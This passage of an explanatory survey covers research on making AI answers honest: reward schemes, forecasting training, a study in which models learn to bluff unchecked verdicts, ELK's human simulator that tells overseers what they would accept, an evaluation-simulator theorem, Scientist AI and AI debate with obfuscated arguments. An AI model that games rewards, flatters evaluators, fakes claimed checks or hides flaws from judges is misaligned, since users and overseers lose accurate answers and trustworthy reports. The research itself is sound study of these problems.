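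Binary RAR rewards "I don't know" as highly as a correct answer. In the terms of Kalai and colleagues, this sets the confidence threshold for answering at 100 percent, and a model optimized only for this reward would always abstain or say almost nothing. Chen and colleagues prevented this by adding a penalty to the training objective for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. When they made the penalty too weak, the model gave very short, uninformative answers.

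They also tried a graded reward, the share of an answer's claims that the web pages support. This fits Wei's list better, since it ranks answers more finely. It reduced errors, but the model learned to add true statements that were irrelevant or trivial. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under the all-or-nothing reward. A graded score helps when every part of it measures something the developer wants, as distances between atoms do for AlphaFold. Here it gave the model more ways to earn credit without answering the question.

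This kind of reward measures agreement with the retrieved pages. A false claim gets the full reward if no retrieved passage contradicts it. If a registration deadline has changed and the stored pages still show the old one, an answer that correctly gives the new date fails.

### Forecasts scored by what happened

Developers can't score a forecast of the 2030 poverty rate until the government publishes the figure. But they can train a model on questions about other events that happened after its training data ended. That data doesn't include the outcomes, so developers can ask about these events as if they were still in the future.

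*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,028 events from Polymarket, a betting site. It used several dates before each event was settled, giving 3,965 event-date pairs. For each pair, the model could search only news published by that date, and then gave a probability to every possible outcome. A version of the Brier score measured how closely these probabilities matched what happened.

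The researchers tested the trained model on 230 later events, from March to May 2026. Training improved its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 (lower is better), and its top-ranked outcome was correct 50.5 percent of the time, up from 41.6. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. On another benchmark, FutureX, the model's score improved from 0.612 to 0.528. These gains brought GLM-4.5-Air, a fairly small model, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0.624 and 0.497 on the two tests. GLM-4.5-Air was still less accurate than the crowd's forecasts on the first test.

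The trained model improved mostly at turning evidence into probabilities. When Ye and colleagues gave the original and trained models the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. Articles that the trained model found improved the score of every model that read them, but only by 0.011 to 0.016.

Ye and colleagues also found that a common training method, GRPO, can undermine a proper scoring rule. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and favours answers that score above the group's average. The usual version then divides each answer's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. When an event has a 70 percent chance and the model's forecasts cluster near 70 percent, a small change in the forecast alters the Brier score 2.3 times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. This difference makes 70 percent the best forecast,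 but dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. By their formula, training would then push the model towards about 84 percent, and that target would rise further as the forecasts rose. In their experiments, the division made forecasts too extreme, although the model picked the right outcome about as often as without it. They therefore left it out.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained an even smaller model on more than 2,100 settled Polymarket questions. Training improved its calibration by 30 to 40 percent. On 265 questions, it practically tied with Claude Opus 4.5, scoring 0.254 against 0.256, at about 5 percent of the cost.

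The best AI systems may now forecast about as well as the best people. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds no clear difference between them and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the human forecasts come from a single round in 2024. Its earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), reported that in April superforecasters still led the best AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on questions from prediction markets. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the age of the human baseline does weaken the comparison.

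Training on past events works less well for distant forecasts. The outcome of each training event has to become known after the model's original training data ends but before the forecasting training begins. In AlphaBet, the dates of the training forecasts spanned only seven months, so the model never learned from a forecast four years ahead. The accuracy of its forecast of the 2030 poverty rate would depend on whether skill at predicting the next few weeks or months carries over to the next few years.

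### Paying for a verdict that nobody checked

Some checks can confirm only one of two possible answers. Running a program can prove that it has a bug, but a program that passes every test may still have one. Bottman and Oblomkov studied what a model learns if it is also rewarded for the answer that the check can't confirm (*Honesty Is a Race*, 2026).

In one experiment, a model judged short Python functions, half of them faulty. One had n − 2 in a formula where it should have had n − 1. The model could answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the function should fail. A program then ran the function on that input, and the model received a reward of r if the function failed and nothing otherwise. Or the model could answer "correct" and receive a reward of b without any check, even if the function was faulty.

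Most of the experiments used logic puzzles with the same structure. The model read a list of facts and rules and had to decide whether a given statement followed from them. The researchers could check both answers exactly, but they deliberately gave a reward of b for an unproved claim that the statement followed, so that this claim had the same role as "correct" in the programming task. To measure honesty, they took the puzzles where the statement did not follow and calculated the share in which the model said so. They classed a training run as having survived if honesty was at least 60 percent at the end, and as having collapsed if it was 20 percent or less.

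Let p be the share of the model's checkable attempts that pass the check. A bluff earns b and a successful attempt earns r, so an attempt earns p × r on average. GRPO favours whatever earns more, so honesty should survive if p × r is greater than b. One model started with p = 0.66. If a bluff earns 1 and a successful attempt earns 1.39, an attempt earns 0.66 × 1.39 = 0.92 on average, less than a bluff, and the model should learn to bluff. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, r would have to be more than ten times b.

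Bottman and Oblomkov tested this prediction in seven conditions, including two programming models and a model that could abstain on school mathematics. No run with p·r/b above 1 ended in collapse. Runs with a ratio well below 1 generally collapsed, while some just below 1 recovered.

The result for abstention bears on the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. In that experiment, "I don't know" earns reward without being checked, and collapse means that the model gives this reply even when it could have answered correctly. The model was right 70.1 percent of the time before training, which puts the threshold at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3 points per error. The penalty for 90 percent confidence is 9 points, which gives a ratio of 0.78, and both runs at that ratio collapsed. A penalty that is sensible for an exam may therefore train a weak model to stop answering.

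To find out why some runs below the threshold recovered, the researchers used a control they call a lottery. It gave a reward of r at random, with probability equal to the model's original p, whether or not the attempt was valid. At the start, attempts had the same expected reward as under the real checker, but the model could not increase it by getting better at them. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the nine runs with the real checker survived.

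Under the checker, p rises as the model practises. At a ratio of 0.95, honesty in four runs fell to between 6 and 48 percent, then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent. By then, p had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which put the ratio above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, because the model's attempts have to improve before bluffing drives them out. Before some of the runs had finished, they predicted that a weaker model at a ratio of 0.92 would have a 4 to 13 percent chance of winning, and it won none of its three runs.

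Above the threshold, honesty often falls before it rises. The reason is that "correct" is the right answer for half of the functions, and when training reinforces it there, the model also says it more often about faulty ones. To first order, a training step makes the model more honest only if

p·r/b > 1 + κ,

where κ measures the pull from the cases in which the unchecked answer is right. (Strictly, p here gives more weight to cases on which the model still wavers.) The pull fades as the model learns to handle those cases. On the puzzles, runs at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 dipped from 99 percent honest to between 84 and 94 percent, then recovered to between 94 and 98. On code, runs at 1.25 fell almost to zero and were still climbing when training ended. A developer who looked at the results too early would have concluded that the reward had failed.

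Simply raising r doesn't solve the problem, because a model rewarded too much for finding bugs starts to report them in good programs. The researchers calculated a ceiling for r of about 2.2 on code, and trained each of the two programming models once below it and once above it. With r at 2, the models still recognized 79 and 78 percent of correct programs, about as many as before training. With r at 3, they recognized only 45 and 52 percent.

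Bottman and Oblomkov instead recommend a schedule they call "generous, then cut". The developer first trains at a ratio well above 1, with the checker running, and lowers the payoff once the model's own p is high enough. They rewarded the model with p = 0.66 only for answers it could prove, which raised its p to 0.77. At the payoff of 1.39, this increased its ratio from 0.92 to 1.07. In three runs it stayed at least 67 percent honest throughout and ended between 78 and 82 percent. The original model, trained at that payoff from the start, fell to between 4 and 15 percent and ended between 20 and 47. The models were all small, with at most 3.8 billion adjustable numbers, and each programming result comes from a single run, so the exact thresholds may not hold for larger systems.

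The researchers also tested whether the collapsed models had forgotten how to solve the puzzles. Before training, they had fitted a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether a statement follows from the facts. When they applied it to ten collapsed models, the models answered that nearly every statement followed. But given one puzzle whose statement did follow and one whose statement didn't, the probe still ranked the two correctly 92 to 99 percent of the time.

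## The view that feedback trains a model to satisfy its evaluator

The collapsed models in Bottman and Oblomkov's puzzles gave the answer that was rewarded, although they apparently still had the information to give the right one. Some researchers expect the same problem wherever the evaluator, the person or system whose judgement sets the reward, can be wrong. They think a model learns which answers its evaluator accepts, and that these are the honest answers only as long as the evaluator can tell honest answers from dishonest ones.

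### Beliefs and aims

Yudkowsky argues that training corrects an AI's beliefs much more reliably than its aims. A system that misunderstands the weather will predict rain on dry days, and training can use each failed prediction to correct it. Good reasoning is also useful in every field, so a fault that spoils a system's predictions in biology will probably spoil its predictions in economics too. Training doesn't correct aims in this way, because a system that has an entirely different aim, but has worked out that behaving well is the way to achieve it, earns the same reward as a system with the intended aim.

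Critics reply that developers choose the reward, so training can correct anything the reward measures. If half of the training examples penalized lying, a lie would lower the model's reward as much as a bad forecast would. The feedback could also become more detailed as the model improved, so a model with a crude rule about lying would learn the exceptions. This reply is fair, but the evaluator can penalize only the lies it catches.

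For question-answering, the argument applies to half of the problem. Suppose a state has moved its voter registration deadline and most residents still remember the old date. A language model that learns to predict both official notices and residents' messages has to know both dates, and training on its prediction errors will correct mistakes about either one. But the date it gives users who ask depends on which answers the developer rewards.

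*ELK And The ProblOf Truthful AI* (2022), a blog post, describes a hypothetical model that is asked what happens if you break a mirror and answers "seven years of bad luck". Asked whether this is true, the model says it is a superstition. The first answer came from continuing the text in a familiar way, not from ignorance. A developer could try to fix this by labeling a long list of answers as true or false, then rewarding the model for those labeled true and penalizing it for those labeled false. If every label is right, the rules "tell the truth" and "say what the questioner thinks is true" both fit, and the scores can't show which one the model has learned. If one label is wrong and the model detects the error, only the second rule fits every label.

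### A diamond behind a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned this choice between two rules into a research problem, usually called ELK. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery that is too complicated for the owner to operate. The AI's predictor takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI searches for actions that lead to good-looking footage.

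A powerful search might find actions that replace the diamond with a fake, or that tamper with the camera. The footage would look perfect, and the owner would approve the plan. But the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. If the owner could ask it whether the diamond was still there and get an honest answer, they could reject the plan.

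Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. The developers train it on simple break-ins, where people can tell what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly about complicated ones. Two very different reporters would get a perfect score in this training:

- The *direct translator* finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words. The predictor might record what is at each point in space, while the owner thinks in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag", so the translator has to convert one into the other.
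- The *human simulator* looks only at the actions and the footage, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

In the simple break-ins, people draw the right conclusion, so both reporters give the same answers. If a thief leaves a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe.

### Trying to rule out the simulator

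The 2021 report is organized as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a situation where the method could still produce the human simulator.

One proposal is to collect harder examples. A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and labels the footage with what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, but an observer checks for only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and decides that the camera is fine. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer and loses reward. The breaker replies that a reporter could instead simulate a person who checks for all 100 flaws. That reporter would match every label the operator can provide, but would still miss tampering that relied on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

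The builder can give the operator AI research assistants to help people understand more of what the predictor has learned. But ordinary training may acquire knowledge with far fewer resources than any process that also explains it to people. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold with a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second system might take far more resources to train.

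Another proposal is to penalize complicated reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator seems to need only a kind of dictionary. But the size of that dictionary depends on the predictor. If the predictor represents the room atom by atom, the rule for getting from atoms to "the diamond is in the room" could be longer than a description of human reasoning, and the penalty would then favour the simulator.

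The builder can also test the reporter with a different predictor. The blog post compares this to giving a suspect translator of Chinese a recording in Japanese. Someone who "translates" it just as fluently was probably making everything up. A direct translator should produce nonsense when the predictor's internal workings change, but a human simulator would still work because it needs only the predicted footage. The builder could therefore penalize reporters that work with many predictors. But a human simulator could first check whether it is connected to the usual predictor and produce nonsense if it isn't. This check would take little computation if the predictor were simple to describe, as a simulation based on a few physical laws might be.

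The game continued in a contest for new proposals. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes counterexamples to some entries, including a human simulator whose output is so scrambled that tests meant to detect human simulators miss it.

The breaker can win a round by describing a situation that is possible but unlikely. Christiano and colleagues concede that the example with atoms is not very realistic. They use this standard because a method that works on today's systems could fail on much more capable ones, when people might not notice. They were still fairly hopeful that some method could meet it. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists at perhaps 50 percent, and they found no decisive counterexample to some ways of penalizing slow or inconsistent reporters. A simulator has to keep its stories consistent across many different situations, which may take more computation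 than reporting what the predictor has inferred. The counterexamples show that a perfect score on questions people can judge is not enough to identify an honest reporter, but they don't show that such a reporter is improbable.

### The weather reporter

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) replaced the story of the vault with definitions and proofs. Its main example is an AI that receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. The developers see the same reports, so they can easily check an answer about the temperature. They give a reward of 1 if the answer matches the report and 0 otherwise.

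Nobody has measured the sunshine, which Friedl and colleagues call Y. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI may be able to infer it, but the developers have nothing to compare its answer with. Y is a *latent* variable, one that the person asking can't observe. In the researchers' causal influence diagram, where arrows show what affects what, there are arrows from the sunshine to the measurements but none to the reward.

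They then define two properties of an answer D = y to a question about Y. The answer is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if y is the value that the AI considers most probable, so that for every other possible value ŷ,

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o).

Here o is everything the AI observes when it answers, and the subscript A means that the probabilities come from the AI's own model of the world. If the AI gives sunshine a probability of 60 percent, rain 20 percent and fog 20 percent, it is honest to say that the sun is shining, even if it turns out to be foggy. This definition requires only the AI's best guess, while the calibration rewards of Damani and colleagues also depend on a stated probability.

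People who honestly say what they believe can still give false answers, either because they lack information or because they have a wrong picture of the world. A football referee who lacks information may rely on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time and repeat one of their rare mistakes. Nobody in that position could have done better. A referee with a wrong picture of the world may have linesmen who are always right, but overrule a correct call in the mistaken belief that someone has bribed them.

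Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide under two conditions, which rule out these problems. First, the AI's observations must determine the right answer. Second, the AI must be "robustly capable" (able to find the best way of answering even when its surroundings change), or close to it. For example, suppose the wind gauge jams at zero and the developers check answers against another weather station. A robustly capable AI that learns of the fault will stop repeating "no wind" and estimate the wind from its other information.

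The proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an agent that performs almost optimally under every such change must have an almost correct model of what causes what. Let δ be the most reward the AI ever loses, on average, compared with the best possible policy. The errors in its probabilities are then at most Cδ for some constant C. Since the observations settle the answer, the correct value has a true probability of 1, so the AI gives it at least 1 − Cδ and gives each wrong value at most Cδ. Once Cδ is below one half, the correct value must be the AI's best guess. If Cδ is 0.1, for instance, the AI gives the correct value a probability of at least 0.9. (The theorem covers almost all environments in which the answer affects nothing except the reward, so it leaves out forecasts that change what they predict.)

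Rewarding true answers encourages honest ones, even when the AI is less capable. A referee who earns a bonus for every call that a perfect video review confirms does best by making the calls he believes are right. This supports training on exact checks. The paper's negative results concern evaluators who can be wrong.

### An engineer who misses some bugs

Friedl and colleagues illustrate these results with an AI that learns to classify code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer judges the code, and the AI gets a reward when its answer matches the engineer's. Suppose two models train on 1,000 programs and can both recognize every bug. The first reports whether the code is correct, and the second predicts what the engineer will decide.

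| Engineer's verdicts in training | Reward for the honest model | Reward for the model that predicts the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Always misses one kind of bug, which 30 programs have | 970 | 1,000 |
| Wrong about 30 programs, unpredictably | 970 | 970 |
| All correct | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first row illustrates what Friedl and colleagues call a learnable mistake. From what the model can see, its best guess about the engineer's verdict differs from its best guess about the code. They prove that if an evaluator makes such mistakes in training, every robustly capable model will be dishonest. They call such a model an evaluation simulator, because it answers with what its evaluator would accept as true. This is the same idea as the human simulator, except that the evaluator can also be a machine.

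The word "every" is justified only if optimization is perfect. A model that earns 970 points may still be honest, although further training would reward it for giving the wrong answer on the other 30 programs. The proof also establishes less than the label suggests. It shows only that the model repeats the engineer's predictable errors, and such a model could still be honest about other kinds of code.

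Evaluators often make predictable mistakes. For example, users favored agreeable responses in the ratings that OpenAI used to train GPT-4o. Evaluators can make a similar mistake when a model is asked, "Did you check that citation or guess?" If they accept "I checked" whenever the citation is right, they will reward the model for claiming checks it never made.

In the third row, the engineer makes no mistakes in training, so the scores can't separate the two models. Later, someone submits a program with a bug so well hidden that the engineer would miss it. The honest model answers "incorrect" and the evaluation simulator answers "correct". Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce the evaluation simulator even though every training label was right. The argument has four steps:

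1. Define one reward, U, that pays for the true answer and another, Ũ, that pays for matching the evaluator.
2. If the evaluator is always right in training, the same answers earn the most under U and under Ũ.
3. A model that pursues Ũ in every situation therefore gets a perfect score in training.
4. If the training method is indifferent between models with perfect scores, it may produce this one.

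The second row belongs with the third, because when mistakes are unpredictable, the best guess about the engineer's verdict is still the truth.

The ambiguity is the same as in the maze where every door is red. It arises if there is even one kind of situation outside training in which the evaluator would err, and any human evaluator will face some. An evaluator that could judge every possible question correctly would avoid the problem, but then nobody would need the AI to find out what was true.

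### What "may produce" leaves open

The theorem about perfect feedback shows that training *may* produce an evaluation simulator, but not how likely this is. It would hold whether a training method produced one every time or once in a million attempts. The theorem matters to a developer who wants a guarantee like the one Lean's kernel provides for proofs, because it rules out certainty that training will avoid producing a simulator. It can't be used to predict how the next model will turn out.

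The argument also depends heavily on the indifference in step 4. According to the paper's abstract, no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. The theorem applies only to such strategies that are also indifferent between robustly capable agents. This is a narrower claim, because a method can score only behaviour and still favour some agents with perfect scores over others.

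Real training methods almost certainly reach some solutions much more easily than others, because they start from particular parameter values, often those left by earlier training on text, and change them in small steps. If a model already represents whether a statement is true, using that information may take less change than building a model of one particular engineer. But the model has also been trained on a great deal of text by people who make predictable mistakes, so it may already have a good model of engineers. Experiments on how honesty generalizes could test which solution training tends to produce.

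Friedl and colleagues count a strategy as indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. The theorem is then close to a restatement of its premise, because developers who can't rule out the simulator can't be certain that they have avoided it. It is still useful because it shows that more correct labels of the same kind won't change this. The developers need a reason to believe that their method favors honesty.

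The theorem also assumes that the AI and the developers represent the world with the same variables. Without this assumption, honesty would probably be harder to achieve. If an AI had no concept that matched "sunshine", it would be unclear what counted as an honest answer about sunshine. Christiano and colleagues were especially worried about such mismatches. The assumption seems reasonable for everyday questions, since a model trained on human text needs something like our concept of a poverty rate to predict what people write about it.

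The remaining assumption is that the developers' feedback depends only on what they can observe, normally the model's behaviour and not its beliefs. Access to the model's internals could change this. The probe that Bottman and Oblomkov used found information in their collapsed models that the models' answers no longer showed. If such a probe read beliefs reliably, the developers could reward answers that match beliefs, and the honest model and the simulator would receive different rewards. Yudkowsky warns that training against a detector also rewards thoughts that the detector can't read. Whether developers can avoid this problem is central to proposals that use the model itself as a source of ground truth.

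### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, a design led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, would remove the evaluator's approval from training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that only assigns probabilities to statements.

Its training data would separate facts from claims. Most text would become records of who said what, such as "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025: The Earth is constantly accelerating upward". That record is true even though the claim isn't. Only direct measurements, results of computations and proven statements would appear as plain facts.

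Whenever a record shows that someone claimed X, the system must assign a probability to "X is true" as one possible explanation for the claim. In the dispute about bison and broccoli, for example, the data might contain the original study's conclusion, its critics' objections and measurements from other trials. "The diet improves health" is a single hypothesis that has to fit all of these records. A user could then ask whether nutritionists would say that the diet works, or whether it works, and the system would treat these as two questions with possibly different answers, whereas an evaluation simulator would not distinguish them.

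The target for training is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a set of starting assumptions (the prior) and a fixed collection of data. Developers must never reward the system for the effects of its answers, including whether people like them. Bengio and colleagues call a system honest if its probabilities follow from the prior and the data and serve no other purpose. An honest system can still be wrong, because the data may be thin or the prior bad.

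Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI, citing a 2025 version of the design. Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both 2026 papers. In theory, however, the newer design does not satisfy the indifference condition. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that exactly one predictor minimizes, and that predictor has a definite answer to every question, including those about things nobody has observed. An honest model and a simulator therefore could not both minimize the objective.

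The difficulty then lies in what the system's statements mean. Most of its hypotheses never appear in the data as established facts, so no label ties "the diet improves health" to the diet's actual effects. The statement could come to mean "well-informed people say the diet improves health". Bengio and colleagues argue that training should favor the literal meaning because it explains the data more simply. One fact about the diet can account for measurements, studies and arguments from many sources, while a distorted meaning would need extra exceptions to fit them all. This argument is plausible where measurements exist or where people disagree for good reasons. It is weaker where nearly everybody shares a mistake and nobody has measured the answer, because the common belief then explains the records about as well as the truth would.

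Bengio and colleagues describe these claims about meaning as premises that need testing. They also write that their design only partly solves ELK. The system must express its reasoning in sentences whose probabilities affect the final answer, so a false explanation should reduce its accuracy. But the network might hold knowledge that it cannot put into sentences, and that knowledge might never affect its answers.

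The main theorem in their paper concerns danger, which they separate from honesty. They consider harms that would require many coordinated errors, and show that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training has favoured some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be small because few predictors would make such a coordinated set of errors by chance, and that C should be small because training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. They have not measured either number. The bound does not require a full solution to ELK, but it does not cover an isolated false answer about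 a diet or a deadline.

Bengio and colleagues have so far listed requirements for Scientist AI but have not supplied a finished method for converting text into records. They intend to train the system from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model. They propose testing whether it gives consistent answers when a statement is rephrased or translated, and whether it keeps "X is true" apart from "someone said X". But testers can mark an answer as false only if they already know the truth, so a system that had learned to say what well-informed people say could pass on every question that those people get right.

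## The view that AIs can be made to check one another

Someone who can't tell whether an answer is right may still be able to follow an argument about it. A beginner at Go can't judge a champion's move, but can watch an equally strong opponent try to refute it and count the score at the end. Some researchers hope to build a similar game for answering questions, in which AIs look for each other's mistakes and the best way to win is to tell the truth.

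### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the best-known version of this idea in *AI safety via debate*. Two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers would train the players by self-play, as DeepMind trained AlphaZero. After training, the model could give users only its opening answer, because it would have learned to open with answers that survive a debate.

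In one example, two players debate where a judge should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one has no good reply. The judge never hears most of the arguments about either place. But if both players are strong, each has chosen the best reply at every turn, so the arguments the judge hears are evidence about the rest. Similarly, a single game between two professionals is evidence about which is better.

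All of this depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues show that this can hold for an ideal judge, but they leave it to experiments to determine whether it holds for human judges.

### How one small check can settle a large question

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16. The right answer is 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says 7. She must then split the range in half and give counts for the two halves that add up to 7, so at least one count is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to split it again.

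| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 9 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 9 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 3. The judge has done four additions and checked one number. For a range of about a billion numbers, the debate would take only 30 halvings. If Alice had said 6, she could have given the true count every time, and Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

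Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity classes, which group problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. A judge working alone can settle problems that it can solve in a reasonable time (the class P). If an AI supplies a solution for the judge to check, like a completed sudoku, the judge can also settle problems in NP. With a debate of reasonable length, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomically long time. They include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. ("Reasonable" here means that the requirement grows as a fixed power of the problem's size.)

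The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to achieve it.

A small experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole picture, and one had to lie about which digit it was. They took turns revealing pixels, six in total, to a judge that could see nothing else. The judge recognized 59.4 percent of digits from six random pixels. In the debates, the honest player won 88.9 percent of the time if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74.4 percent if the liar could change its answer during the debate.

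The players could choose which pixels to show but couldn't fake any. Irving and colleagues stress that debate needs evidence of this kind, since two AIs can't usefully debate the result of a coin toss if nobody reveals the coin. The judge can settle a debate about Michigan's registration deadline by opening the state's website. The 2030 poverty rate can't be looked up yet, though a debate about it can still expose a bad argument.

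Debate meets some of the five requirements for a good target. It provides material to learn from, because self-play can produce any number of arguments, and it gives a graded score if several judges vote. It provides no ground truth of its own, and its check is only as faithful as the judge's last step. The check can be repeated quickly and easily only if the judge is a machine. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts, but that model would be another proxy.

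### Arguments too large to pin down

Bob beat Alice because he could count the primes in each half. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes the obfuscated-arguments problem, which arose when people debated physics questions without that advantage. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, but neither could find the mistake.

A dishonest debater can hide the flaw in an argument, as in an example using RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can pick a number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater may not know which. A debater who always knew could find the factors by repeatedly halving the search range,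 and the security of RSA encryption depends on factoring being too hard.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is so much harder than testing. They were more worried by the physics debates, in which the dishonest debater could use a general method. The debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if their answer is wrong, argues that the claim supports the answer, and then repeats the process. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible false claims to prove almost anything.

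An honest argument can also be long and complicated, and a dishonest opponent can object that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge hears the same exchange whether the argument is sound or flawed. Spot checks don't help much when a single mistake can ruin the argument. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, checking 20 at random finds the error 2 percent of the time. If 100 steps had to be wrong before the conclusion failed, the same 20 checks would find at least one of them about 88 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes.

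### Writing everything out, or estimating where the flaw is

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid the problem by requiring the whole argument to be written out in steps that a person could judge. The opponent can then point to an error in a particular step, and the judge checks only that step. They prove that the honest side can win with a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is, so a person could judge just a few sentences to supervise a model that drafts long contracts.

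This works only if a model can write such an argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI's own reasoning can be short while the version that people could check is too long to produce. For instance, a model that writes software would have to document why every part of its code works.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, go back to splitting a claim into parts but change what the opponent does:

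1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
3. Alice chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach something that a person can judge.

Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she is wrong, and the amount grows with the size of the error. The last payoff depends on a person's judgement, and the earlier ones depend on whether Bob's new probabilities agree with his previous ones.

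Suppose Alice's conclusion needs ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither player knows which. Bob can say that one of them is false and that each has a 90 percent chance of being true, which is enough to reject Alice's conclusion. Whichever subclaim she picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points and she gains very little. To gain more, she would have to know which subclaim is false, and she doesn't.

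Bob could try the same tactic against a correct argument. He could doubt each of ten true subclaims a little, reject the conclusion, and lose only a small amount on each subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore promise success only for *stable* arguments. An argument is stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, for some small number ρ.

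Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most studies do. Her claim fails only if at least 10 of the 40, or a quarter, are wrong, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 20 percent chance of failing. An argument that depends on all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10, so if each subclaim has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion could have a 50 percent chance of failing.

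If the argument is stable, an honest prover who can answer all the subclaims wins against any estimator. An honest estimator wins on average against any dishonest prover, whether or not the argument is stable. The method rejects a true answer if only unstable arguments support it. This is a sensible way to fail, but it leaves some correct answers unrewarded.

The guarantees are also less practical than they may sound. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, while the reward in the final round can be as high as 1. Such a small reward would be hard to detect in training. The amount of computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per level, which is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way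 that made its main theorem wrong. Three of the current authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

### Judges who read a debate

The clearest gains have come from experiments in which the debaters knew something the judge didn't. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. Two AIs that could read the story argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge couldn't read it, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the text. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single AI arguing for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

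| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

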